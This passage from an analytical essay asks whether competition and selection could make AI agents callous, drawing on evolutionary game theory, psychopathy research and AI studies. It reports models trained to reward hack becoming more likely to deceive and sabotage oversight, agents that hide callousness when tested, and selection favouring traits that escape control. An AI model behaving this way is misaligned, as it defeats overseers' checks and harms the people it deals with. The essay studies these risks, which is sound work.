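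Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to strengthen the effect by telling a model during training that cheating was unsafe and unacceptable. The model kept cheating but still did not become broadly misaligned. They suspect that their models learned a collection of tricks instead of a new character. But both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on examples of bad conduct. The researchers also allow that longer or better-tuned reward training might have changed the result.

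*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, reports an intermediate result. Versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini trained to reward hack were more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on the main test of broad misalignment. Much of the disagreement between these studies may therefore come from differences in the models and tests they used.

Cheating on code tests concern for others only indirectly, because the training tasks have no victim. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans tested it more directly in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*. They rewarded a model for its own payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then gave it other tasks, including the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say. The model was consistently more selfish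 than before its training.

One would expect that if the training had lowered *w*, the weight the model gives to another's welfare. The opponent was cooperative, so the model did not need to defect in self-defence. But the reward counted only the model's own payoff, so the result does not show that every goal has this effect. Training the same model on the two players' combined payoff would show whether the selfishness came from pursuing a goal at all or from pursuing its own payoff.

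The remedies also have limits. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained with an inoculation prompt can later misbehave when given a similar sentence, even one with the opposite meaning. This was less common but still occurred when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, as it would in reward training. They also trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct. These models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

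### What is left for rivalry to do

If Byrnes is right, competition would not make an agent callous, but it could lead a callous agent to do more harm. Such an agent would harm rivals, customers and bystanders alike whenever it benefited, and having rivals would give it more opportunities to do so. Rivals might also change how it plans. One of Byrnes's commenters was more worried about AI in policing and war than in programming, because an AI that expects opponents to make their best possible move has a reason to sabotage them in advance.

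If Byrnes is wrong, at least about agents built on human text, these agents start with something like ordinary human concern for others, and competition would have to remove it to make them callous. Competition could do this by rewarding agents for beating others, or by weeding out the considerate ones. Byrnes notes that many less pessimistic people see ruthless superintelligence as an odd hypothetical, or as something that a competitive race, careless programmers or malicious people might produce.

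The evidence from current language models is mixed. Reward learning can make a model more selfish or dishonest even without competitors, but the effect varies between models and depends partly on how the training presents the behaviour. To separate the effect of pursuing a goal from the effect of competition, researchers could train copies of one model to pursue the same profit goal, some with competitors and some without, and then offer each copy a small gain at a bystander's expense. If the copies trained alone took the gain just as often, competition would not be needed to explain their callousness.

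## Which dispositions competition selects for

Even if no single agent learned to be callous, a population of agents could grow more callous because people kept the callous ones and dropped the rest. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that something like this will probably happen. He claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If he is right on both counts, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

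### The case for selfish AI

The biologist Richard Lewontin described three conditions under which natural selection occurs. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all of them.

1. **Variation:** individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many kinds of agent.
2. **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers adapt existing models, and even when they train a new one from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before.
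3. **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others. People adopt agents that are useful, or that merely seem useful, and competitors imitate them.

Under these conditions, a trait with a small advantage can spread to most of a population. Suppose that 90 of 100 trading agents follow the rule "don't break the law" and the other 10 follow a laxer rule that Hendrycks imagines, "don't get caught breaking the law". In each round, operators replace each strict agent with one copy and every 10 lax agents with 11. The lax share rises from 10% to 10.9% after one round and passes 50% after 24. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters rather than the number of years. Operators who updated their agents weekly would have a lax majority in under six months.

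But Lewontin's conditions do not determine which agents gain. If customers preferred strict agents by the same margin, the lax ones would disappear instead. Hendrycks therefore needs a reason to expect selfishness in particular, and he offers two. First, an agent with weaker constraints has more options, since it can obey the law or break it, whichever benefits it more. Second, evolution has produced selfish behavior in animals. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. This behavior can evolve without any malice, because a gene for sparing the cubs would spread more slowly.

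The argument that having more options helps an agent works better for an agent acting alone than for one that needs others' trust. Suppose a contract would earn a seller 6 if it is honest and 10 if it cheats. If the buyer can tell which sellers would cheat, it will give the contract to an honest one, which then earns 6 while a seller who would cheat earns nothing. The honest seller does better here because it has fewer options and the buyer can see that.

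Hendrycks also considers why evolution might favour kindness to humans. Animals help partners who may repay them, relatives who share their genes, and members of their own group. He expects none of these reasons to apply to humans once AI systems are far more capable, because humans would have little to offer, would not be related to the AIs, and would weaken any group they joined. He also does not count on intelligence making AI systems moral. For that to protect humans, reason would have to be able to discover moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and AI systems would have to act on them.

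However, his "selfishness" is much broader than callousness. It means behaviour that helps an agent's information spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. An AI that people keep because it is charming counts as selfish, and so does one that would sacrifice itself for other AIs but neglects humans. Selection could therefore favour selfishness in his sense without favouring agents that resemble psychopaths.

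### Breeders and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks had the wrong kind of selection in mind. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Those conditions also hold when a breeder chooses every parent. Blind selection, where nobody chooses, tends to produce selfish animals because those that protect themselves and seize resources usually leave more offspring. Breeders can reverse this. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding.

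Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are like domesticated dogs. An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and people decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. They expect developers to try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, which should put those traits at a disadvantage. On their reading, Hendrycks uses Lewontin's broad definition of natural selection to show that AI undergoes it, but predicts what AI will become using a narrower definition that covers only blind selection.

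They also point out that AI lineages are messier than animal lineages. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, and engineers can foresee some effects of a change, so they make large changes where evolution mostly makes small ones. This weakens the comparison with animals, but it does not show whether AI will become more or less considerate.

Hendrycks anticipated the objection about breeding in an appendix to his paper. He argues that developers under market pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, even if they would ideally want something else. If one company bred selfishness out of its agents, another could sell agents that were more selfish and more successful. He sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection under these conditions, and concludes that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. People may also come to depend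 on an agent so heavily that they can no longer remove it.

Boudry and Friederich answer that fierce competition has made some dangerous products safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its engineers don't fully understand it. But they see no reason for this to favour selfishness, since breeders shaped dogs without knowing anything about DNA.

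These examples are less reassuring when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. Airline passengers have a strong reason to choose safe airlines because they could die in a crash. A wholesaler that buys a trading agent does not suffer when the agent ruins a rival, and may even profit. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that people have bred some dogs to attack other animals and strangers, and they warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) similarly expects governments to reject AI that turns on its makers, though they might well want robots that kill other people. A callous trading agent could likewise obey its owner and be merciless to everyone else. Domestication is therefore a poor reason to expect agents to spare their owners' rivals, even though it is a good reason to expect them not to exploit their owners.

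Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because an accident harms neighbours who were never the reactor's customers. But Boudry attributes the trend towards safety mainly to the public's fear of radiation and the strict regulation that followed. The neighbours gained protection because they had political influence, and the owner of a failing drinks wholesaler probably has less of it.

### Traits that breeders cannot see

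People can breed out only the traits they notice. Hendrycks observes that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because some aggressive people behave well whenever they might get caught. He expects the same problem with AI agents that can tell when someone is testing them.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 agents are considerate, 90 are openly callous, and 10 are callous only when nobody would find out. A developer tests them all and removes the 90 openly callous agents. The callous share falls from 10% to 1.1%, but the remaining callous agents all hide it. If they then gain 10% more copies per round than the considerate agents, they will outnumber them after 48 rounds. The lax traders, who had the same advantage but started at 10% and faced no test, took 24 rounds. The test therefore doubles the time available to the developer, who could use it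 to design a better test.

Boudry and Friederich object that such stories are circular, because an agent that hides its selfishness is already selfish. This is a fair criticism if the question is where selfishness comes from. But selection needs only a few callous agents to start with, and imitation of human traders or reward training could supply them. Boudry and Friederich's other point is harder to answer. For selfishness to build up gradually, designers would have to fail at every stage to counter it, and nobody has given a compelling reason to expect that.

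In the 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without that control. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that they think breeder-like control would make catastrophe less likely. But they also warn that any imperfect attempt at control will select for traits that help AI escape it, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*.

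Boudry and Friederich agree that if AI systems copied themselves and competed for computing power without supervision, they could become dangerously selfish. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a response to the newer paper, argues that this is further off than the paper suggests. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long people will control copying. But selection can make a trading agent callous even if it never escapes, as long as its owner keeps renewing its contract.

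### When harming a rival pays

Hammond and colleagues make the more limited claim that competition could select for dispositions such as vengefulness and spite in AI. They use "disposition" to mean a tendency that affects how an agent pursues its goals but is largely independent of what those goals are. They say such selection might happen if developers choose agents by their performance relative to other agents, or if the agents' objectives are fundamentally opposed, as when several try to control the same limited resource.

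Spite means paying a cost in order to impose a loss on another, and a short calculation shows why relative performance matters for it. Suppose that one of *N* agents does something that costs it *c* and costs one rival *d*. The agent's score falls by *c*. The others' total score falls by *d*, so their average falls by *d*/(*N* − 1). The agent's score relative to that average therefore changes by

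*d*/(*N* − 1) − *c*,

which is positive when *d*/(*N* − 1) is greater than *c*. If people make more copies of agents that score above the average of the others, they will favour spite whenever this condition holds.

With *c* = 1 and *d* = 3, each agent's score changes as follows relative to the average of the others.

| Number of agents | Spiteful agent | Victim | Each bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
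| **2** | +2.00 | −2.00 | (none) |
| **3** | +0.50 | −2.50 | +2.00 |
| **4** | 0 | −2.67 | +1.33 |
| **10** | −0.67 | −2.89 | +0.44 |
| **100** | −0.97 | −2.99 | +0.04 |

Spite gives an agent an advantage over a single rival, makes no difference among four agents, and among 100 sets the agent back by almost as much as it gave up to do the harm. The advantage disappears quickly because only the spiteful agent gives anything up, while every bystander shares the benefit. Among three agents, the bystander already gains four times as much as the agent that did the harm.

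If people select on absolute scores instead, the act directly lowers the agent's score by *c*, however many rivals it has. But harming a rival can still raise the score indirectly if the two compete for the same customers. Suppose equal sellers share a market worth 120 and one of them fails. With two sellers, the survivor's sales rise from 60 to 120. With four, each survivor's sales rise from 30 to 40, and with 100, from 1.20 to 1.21. The trading agent that ruined its rival may have gained in this way without anyone comparing their scores. If so, it was an exploiter rather than a spiteful agent, because it profited from the harm.

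The number of agents also matters less when people keep only the winner. Suppose that in a tournament of 100 agents, the leader has 10 points, the runner-up has 9 and nobody else has more than 5. If the runner-up gives up 1 point to reduce the leader's score by 3, it wins 8 to 7. Spite can therefore help an agent win a large tournament, but only if that agent is close to the top. If all 100 had started level, the same act would have put the spiteful agent behind the 98 agents not involved.

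Scoring each agent by its payoff minus the average payoff of the others is equivalent to giving each rival's payoff a weight of *w* = −1/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of agents. With two agents, *w* is −1, as in a prisoner's dilemma tournament that rewards the difference between the players' payoffs. This scoring can make an agent refuse a deal that benefits both sides. If a deal earns the agent 2 and its partner 5, accepting it lowers the agent's relative score by 3 when there are two agents but raises it by about 1.4 when there are ten.

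A company that lets two agents trade against each other and keeps the richer one is therefore selecting for hostility, even if it only wants a good trader. When many agents compete, *w* approaches zero, so an agent gains almost nothing from harming rivals unless the harm benefits it in some other way, but it also has no reason to spare them. This indifference resembles the lack of concern in psychopathy more than spite does. Selection on absolute scores also favours indifference when agents meet only once, because any sacrifice for another agent lowers an agent's own score. When agents meet repeatedly, the sacrifice can be repaid, although a minority of exploiters may survive among the cooperators.

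None of this shows that an agent selected for spite in one contest would be spiteful elsewhere, since it might have learned a trick that works only in that contest. Hammond and colleagues say it is an open question whether rewarding relative performance makes agents more prone to conflict than rewarding absolute performance. They also note that a willingness to punish defectors can sustain cooperation. A single act of punishment can look exactly like spite because it harms both the punisher and the target, but an agent scored on absolute performance can still benefit from it if it prevents enough cheating later. Vengefulness is a crude way to deter cheating, though, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that carefully measured punishments would work better.

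### When competition produces kindness

The bleakest forecast is that competition will leave AI systems with no values except the drive to spread, which Hendrycks calls fitness convergence. If some AIs can edit their own values, those that choose to care only about spreading will outcompete those that also care about beauty, pleasure or other people.

In a December 2025 talk (*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), Beren Millidge disputed that competition has to end this way, pointing out that human kindness itself evolved under harsh competition. People who banded together became much more powerful than people who fought alone. Affection helped hold their groups together, anger helped them punish cheats, and cultures turned what worked into general rules such as "thou shalt not steal". If AI agents face similar conditions, they might develop similar values.

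Millidge also doesn't expect one kind of agent to drive out all others. Many kinds of plankton coexist, even though they compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy's success depends on how common it is. As one species spreads, others gain by specialising against it. But a diverse population isn't necessarily a kind one, since it can include many kinds of exploiter. The argument for kindness depends on six conditions, and AI agents might not meet all of them.

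| Condition | Why it matters | What could differ for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Roughly equal power** | Coalitions can restrain any one member | One agent might become much stronger than the others |
| **Gains from cooperation** | Both sides benefit from trade | Agents with a single fixed goal might have little to trade |
| **A need to prevent cheating** | Many human values exist to discourage it | Agents might read one another's minds, making cheating impossible and these values unnecessary |
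| **Memory and reputation** | Cheats lose future partners | Agents might remember more than humans do |
| **Communication** | Agents can negotiate | Agents might exchange thoughts directly |
| **Limited computing power** | Agents rely on general rules | Agents might calculate exactly when to betray |

The last condition matters most for the comparison with psychopathy. Suppose an agent makes 100 deals and could cheat on any of them. It gains 5 each time it cheats unnoticed and loses 50 each time somebody notices, which would happen in 20 of the deals. If the agent cannot tell which 20, it does better by never cheating, because cheating every time would gain 400 and lose 1,000. It then behaves as though it had a principle against cheating. A more capable agent that can tell which 20 cheats on the other 80, gains 400, and so exploits most of its partners. Better theory of mind could make an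 agent more exploitative in this way, because it helps the agent predict who will notice.

One commenter on Millidge's talk objected that cooperating out of useful habit is no closer to real friendship than calculating each time. This resembles Byrnes's point about kindness that lasts only while it is useful. The objection is convincing for the less capable agent, which would cheat as soon as it learned when cheating was safe. Competition could still produce real concern, as it did in human evolution, but cooperative behaviour alone is not evidence of it.

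### Agents that can be copied and edited

Copying could concentrate power in a single agent. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because rulers had to rely on other people. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land had to worry that the general would try to take the throne. Millidge notes that an AI could send a copy of itself instead and stay in constant contact with it. This would remove one of the main limits on a single agent's power, and with it the rough equality that makes coalitions work. One commenter compared the result to a zombie horde, because an AI that obtains more chips can run more copies, which then seek more chips.

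Copying also changes whom an agent has reason to help. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when the relative's gain, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds what the helper loses. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so a sibling must gain more than twice what the helper loses. Exact copies have a relatedness of 1, so any gain larger than the helper's loss is enough. Humans have a relatedness of 0 to any AI. Easy copying could therefore produce agents that sacrifice more for their copies than most animals do for one another, while showing no concern for anyone else.

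Agents that can edit themselves might not need trust. Millidge suggests that two such agents could merge and pursue some combination of their goals instead of trading. Large numbers of them might form a "super-mind", much as single cells once formed animals. But selection would continue inside it. Some members might start reproducing at the expense of the whole, which Millidge calls "mind cancer". The super-mind would need defences against them.

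Developers can also edit agents, which is a more hopeful difference from evolution. A breeder needs many generations to change a trait, but a developer can alter every copy of a model in one update. If selection had made a trading agent more callous over 24 rounds, a single round of retraining might undo the change, provided the developer noticed the problem and still wanted to fix it after seeing the effect on profits.

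Even if AI agents learn to cooperate, they may cooperate only with one another. One commenter compared them to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, but said a world of only corporations would be dead. Another pointed out that human kindness developed among people of similar power, and that humanity's treatment of other species is not encouraging. A reply, apparently from Millidge, accepted that competition does not always produce goodness, and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans or match the values we consider good.

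The two drinks wholesalers violate several of Millidge's conditions. One is much weaker than the other and will not survive to trade again, and the stronger one's agent can calculate when the weaker one will fail. Competition gives that agent no reason to hold back unless other customers hear what happened and take their business elsewhere.

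## When exploiters persist in a population

Selection can favour callousness without making every agent callous. Exploiters need cooperators to exploit, so they may do well only while they are rare. A population could then remain mostly cooperative, with a small minority of exploiters. Some evolutionary psychologists think this is how psychopathy has survived in humans.

### Psychopathy as a minority strategy

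The psychologist Linda Mealey (1995) worked the idea out in detail in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, using "sociopath" as a broad term that includes psychopaths. She puzzled over why people tend to feel guilty after defecting in a prisoner's dilemma and pleased after cooperating, even though defecting earns more. Following the economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer, she explained this by reputation. Nobody who has a choice will play with a known defector, so the defector loses the chance to gain anything. Guilt and affection make people cooperate even when a short-term calculation favours defecting, and this benefits them over many encounters. People also show these emotions in ways that are hard to control, which helps others judge whom to trust.

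But once people rely on such signals, anyone who can fake them can benefit. Cheats do well while they are rare and their victims are unsuspecting. As cheats become more common, other people get better at spotting them, and the cheats get better at hiding. Mealey therefore expected frequency-dependent selection to keep cheating at a low level that shifts as conditions change.

She thought that two kinds of people fill this niche. Primary sociopaths have an extreme genetic disposition and barely experience guilt, love or empathy. She expected them to make up a small, constant share of every culture. Secondary sociopaths have a milder disposition and normal emotions, but turn to cheating after a harsh upbringing, so she expected their numbers to rise and fall with social conditions.

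Mealey thought that primary sociopaths have a theory of mind. She expected them to predict other people well, but only from the general odds of how people behave, and with no regard for anyone's feelings. They would be like the trading agent that fully foresees its rival's ruin and gives it no weight.

### The hawk-dove game

Biologists often illustrate a balance of this kind with the hawk-dove game, which grew out of John Maynard Smith's work on animal contests in the 1970s. Two animals compete for a resource worth *V*. A hawk fights until it wins or gets injured, while a dove backs down if its opponent fights. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning *V* or losing *C* to injury, so each averages (*V* − *C*)/2. A hawk that meets a dove gets *V*, and two doves get *V*/2 each. With *V* = 4 and *C* = 100, the payoffs to the animal in each row are as follows.

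| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −48 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

Let *p* be the share of hawks in the population. A hawk then averages *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*, and a dove averages (1 − *p*)*V*/2. The difference between them is

(*V* − *pC*)/2,

which is positive when *p* is less than *V*/*C* and negative when it is greater. Hawks therefore spread until they make up *V*/*C* of the population, here 4%, and decline if they exceed it.

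| Share of hawks | Hawk's average payoff | Dove's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 3.48 | 1.98 |
| **4%** | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| **10%** | −1.20 | 1.80 |

The stable share of 4% is close to Mealey's estimate that 3–4% of men are sociopaths, but the match is very weak evidence for her theory. Nobody measured the value of 100 used for *C*, and some value of *C* would fit any prevalence. Setting *C* to about 89 or 333, for example, would fit Sanz-García and colleagues' two estimates of the prevalence of psychopathy, 4.5% and 1.2%, just as well. Testing the theory would require measuring *V* and *C* separately, or changing one of them and checking whether the share of hawks changes as predicted.

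The population is balanced whether 4% of animals always fight or every animal fights in 4% of its contests, so the game also does not show that the same individuals are always hawks. Mealey listed both among the ways evolution can maintain a mixture. The second may be more realistic for AI agents, because many of them are copies of the same model. Each agent in a market could then exploit a partner occasionally, without any being identifiable as the exploiters.

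Whether exploiters stay a minority depends mostly on how much they harm each other when they meet. If *C* is 8 instead of 100, half the population will be hawks, and if it is 4 or less, all of it will be. A failed negotiation between two aggressive trading agents may do little harm to either, since both can find other partners within seconds. Exploiters could therefore be much more common among such agents than among animals that injure one another.

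A single round of the prisoner's dilemma does not support a mixture at all. To compare the games, call an exploiter's payoff against a cooperator *T* and its payoff against another exploiter *P*. A cooperator gets *R* against another cooperator and *S* against an exploiter. Rare exploiters can spread if *T* is greater than *R*, and rare cooperators can spread if *S* is greater than *P*. If both hold, the exploiters' stable share is

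(*T* − *R*) / [(*T* − *R*) + (*S* − *P*)].

In the hawk-dove game, this gives 2/(2 + 48), or 4% again. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gets 0 against a defector, while a defector gets 1, so cooperators die out. Mealey's theory needs something that makes cheating unprofitable once it is common, and she argued that repeated dealings and reputation do this.

### Objections and rival explanations

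The geneticist Wim Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, argued that Mealey's two kinds of sociopath are logically incompatible. She treats them as points on a single continuum, but he saw no way for selection to maintain two stable strategies for one trait in one population.

In the hawk-dove example, the balance determines only the total share of sociopaths. Suppose that 1% of people are primary sociopaths and 3% are secondary. If the primary share doubles to 2%, the secondary share can fall to 2%, and everyone's payoff stays the same. The balance therefore gives no reason to expect the constant share of primary sociopaths that Mealey predicted, though some further mechanism might.

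Crusio also thought the genetic part of the theory was speculation. He found only one piece of evidence for it reasonably solid, a set of twin and adoption studies that attributed about 60% of the variation to genes. He added that living conditions have changed so much in the last few thousand years that the selection pressures may have changed too.

Mealey replied in *Primary sociopathy (psychopathy) is a type, secondary is not* that recent studies supported her by suggesting that psychopathy is a discrete type and that sociopaths have relatively many children. Later research has given little support to either claim. *Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) reviews the evidence on whether psychopathic traits are adaptive and, like Sanz-García and colleagues, treats psychopathy as a matter of degree. It also notes that distinct cheating types are well documented in fish and insects,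 such as the small "sneaker" males of the bluegill sunfish, but not in highly social species.

The evidence on whether psychopathic traits increase reproduction is mixed. In one study that Ene and colleagues reviewed, people past childbearing age who scored higher on the interpersonal traits of psychopathy had more children but fewer grandchildren. Another found that people with more psychopathic traits had fewer children. People with more reckless and antisocial traits also tended to have worse health. Most studies relied on indirect measures, such as how many sexual partners people reported, instead of counting descendants.

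The main rival explanation is that a dangerous early environment makes some children less responsive to stress, and they grow into adults who take risks and pursue short-term gains. These traits could help them where life is likely to be short. In a study of male convicts, those with callous traits had more children if their parents had abused alcohol or drugs than if their parents had not. Ene and colleagues caution that psychologists who use this theory rarely put it in mathematical form, so it is hard to test.

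Others doubt that psychopathy is an adaptation and regard it as a malfunction. Jurjako's *Is psychopathy a harmful dysfunction?* disagrees and defends a version of Mealey's view, partly because the question affects whether psychopathy counts as a mental disorder. If callousness serves the function it evolved for, it is not a disorder under one influential definition.

Hardship might also change how exploiters affect the group as a whole. In *Cooperation and psychopathy*, Testori (2019) simulated a population in which some agents were selfish and sought out risks. These agents could harm the population in good times, but became helpful and sometimes essential in hard ones. If so, the share of such people in a population could depend more on how hard conditions are than on how many other cheats there are.

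Evidence that psychopathic people do worse where there are more of them would distinguish Mealey's theory from others, but Ene and colleagues report none. Researchers cannot vary the number of psychopaths in a town, but they can vary the starting share of exploiters in a population of copied AI agents. If exploiters return to the same share whether they start at 1% or 30%, frequency-dependent selection is at work.

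### What repetition changes

Defecting becomes less attractive when the same two players meet again. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after each round there is a 90% chance of another, so the game lasts ten rounds on average. One player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The other always defects. Their expected totals are as follows.

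| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Constant defector** | 14 | 10 |

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and get 3 points each per round. A defector that meets tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds. Tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each round afterwards, so it earns only 1 point less than a second defector would have.

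If tit-for-tat makes up a share *x* of the population, it averages 9 + 21*x* and a constant defector averages 10 + 4*x*. Tit-for-tat does better when 17*x* is greater than 1, so it spreads once it exceeds 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. This threshold depends heavily on how long the players expect to deal with each other.

| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Share above which tit-for-tat spreads |
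|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 2 | Never |
| **60%** | 2.5 | 50% |
| **75%** | 4 | 20% |
| **90%** | 10 | 5.9% |
| **99%** | 100 | 0.5% |

Tit-for-tat can start from an even smaller share if its players tend to meet each other. When games last ten rounds on average, a tiny group of tit-for-tat players outscores the surrounding defectors if more than 1 in 21 of its members' games are with each other.

Defectors disappear from this game if tit-for-tat agents make up more than 1/17 of the population and take over if the share is smaller, so no mixture of the two is stable. Exploiters can still persist by returning whenever a long period of cooperation has let unconditional cooperators become common. An agent that always cooperates scores 30 in a population of tit-for-tat agents, the same as they do, so unconditional cooperators can spread by chance. They have a slight advantage if remembering what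 each partner did takes tit-for-tat agents even a little effort. A constant defector scores 50 against each unconditional cooperator, so once these cooperators exceed about 44% of the population, a lone defector averages more than 30 and defectors spread again.

### Anonymity, reputation and the choice of partners

Tit-for-tat punishes a defector only if the two meet again and the victim recognises it. A defector that can leave after one round, take a new name and find another tit-for-tat player gets 5 every time, or 50 over ten rounds, while tit-for-tat players who stay together get 30 each. Large anonymous markets with a steady supply of new partners therefore reward exploitation even if nearly everyone in them reciprocates. Tit-for-tat would not help the wholesaler that accepted ruinous credit terms either, because the first loss puts it out of business.

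Fairly small obstacles restore the protection. A defector that must stay with each partner for two rounds averages 3 a round, the same as a cooperator, and one that must stay for three averages only 2.33. Charging a fee for new names also works. If the fee is 2.5, a defector that changes its name every round keeps 2.5 a round, while an honest newcomer that pays once and stays for ten rounds averages 2.75. These obstacles matter for software agents because their owners can often open a new account or start another copy at almost no cost.

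Reputation works even if partners never meet twice, as long as they can learn what an agent did to others. Suppose that each new partner has some chance of knowing the defector's record, and refuses to play if it does. The defector then gets 5 from partners who don't know and nothing from those who do. It earns less than a cooperator's 3 if more than 40% of partners know, so the records don't have to be complete. (Whether language-model agents make use of such records is a matter for experiments.)

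Mealey lists conditions that game theorists have found to discourage cheats, including small groups, accurate memory and punishment that puts little burden on the punisher. She also argues that punishment must be reliable and quick, since sociopaths respond poorly to distant threats. In support, she cites a 1993 estimate by the US National Research Council that raising the chance of prison for a crime by 50% reduces later crime twice as much as doubling the sentence does.

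Human societies differ in how well they meet these conditions. Many hunter-gatherers live in camps of 30 to 40 people, depend on one another for food and childcare, and ostracise those who do not cooperate. Ene and colleagues predict that psychopathic traits would be a disadvantage there, but report that nobody has assessed psychopathy in a small-scale society. For the other extreme, they cite a study of 203 corporate professionals, 3.9% of whom scored at least 30 on the PCL-R, compared with about 1% of the general population. That study cannot show whether companies attract such people, promote them or make them more psychopathic.

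A record protects others only if it is hard to fake. An agent could cooperate in ten small deals, giving up 2 points each time, and then gain 200 points by defecting in one deal with stakes a hundred times higher. Mealey described this arms race, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Construction of Sociobiological Explanations*, neither side wins it permanently.

Choosing partners well requires telling individuals apart. Mealey describes an experiment by Geis and Levy in which people guessed how others had answered a questionnaire about manipulating people. Highly manipulative participants guessed more accurately, but only because they assumed everyone was about average, ignoring the individual differences they had had a chance to observe. Less manipulative participants greatly underestimated how manipulative everyone was, but they could tell who was more manipulative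 than whom.

Mealey concluded that the statistical approach suits encounters with strangers, while the personal approach suits people who can choose their partners. She predicted that sociopaths would do better than average with randomly rotated partners and worse with partners they choose. The two prisoner's dilemma studies she knew of didn't test this prediction, because the sociopaths in them played only against each other.

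Exploiters can also damage the cooperation they depend on. In a laboratory experiment, Testori found that people cooperated less in groups with more members who were highly psychopathic, whatever their own level of these traits. An exploiter's victims may therefore treat others worse, and an observer who used defections to count callous members would overestimate their number.

### Extortion

A constant defector is a crude exploiter, because a partner that retaliates leaves it with almost nothing. The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described a subtler kind in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). They showed that one player can fix the relationship between both players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. They called such strategies zero-determinant strategies, after a step in their proof where a determinant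 equals zero. Extortion strategies are the ones that claim an unfair share, by enforcing

*s*<sub>X</sub> − 1 = χ(*s*<sub>Y</sub> − 1).

Here *s*<sub>X</sub> is the extortioner's average payoff per round, *s*<sub>Y</sub> is its partner's, and 1 is the payoff each gets from mutual defection. The extortion factor χ is greater than 1. If χ = 3, the extortioner gains three times as much as its partner from any cooperation between them.

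The extortioner needs to remember only the last round. For each outcome, it subtracts 1 from both players' payoffs, then subtracts χ times its partner's reduced payoff from its own and multiplies the difference by a small constant. If it cooperated in that round, it adds 1. The result is the probability that it cooperates in the next round. With χ = 3 and a constant of 1/26, the probabilities are as follows.

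| Last round | Calculation | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 1 + (2 − 6)/26 | 85% |
| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | 1 + (−1 − 12)/26 | 50% |
| **Only the partner cooperated** | (4 + 3)/26 | 27% |
| **Both defected** | (0 − 0)/26 | 0% |

This works because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall for ever. Over a long game, its changes towards and away from cooperation must cancel out. The strategy makes the expected change after each round proportional to (its payoff − 1) − 3(partner's payoff − 1), so the long-run average of that expression must be zero, which gives the formula above.

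If the extortioner's partner always defects, both players score 1 point a round. If the partner always cooperates, it scores 1.91 and the extortioner scores 3.73, which is more than the 3 that two cooperators would each get. A partner that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will therefore learn to cooperate more. For every 0.1 the partner gains, the extortioner gains 0.3. Giving in raises the partner's score more than resisting would at every step, but the partner still ends up with a much lower score than the extortioner.

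Press and Dyson pointed out that the extortioner needs no theory of mind, though its partner may. A partner that recognises extortion can refuse to cooperate until it gets a better deal. Full refusal lowers the partner's score by 0.91 points a round and the extortioner's by 2.73, so an extortioner that can also adapt has a strong reason to give way.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had volunteers play against computer programs, some of which used extortion. The extorting programs outscored the people they played, but many people refused to cooperate fully, even though refusing lowered their own earnings. Programs that used a generous strategy earned more in the end than the extorters.

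Extortion also fails when extortioners meet. Each tries to make its own gain three times the other's, and both conditions hold only when each scores 1. An extortioner also ends up with 1 against tit-for-tat, which keeps the two long-run scores equal. Extortioners can therefore do well among agents that give in, but not among agents that reciprocate.

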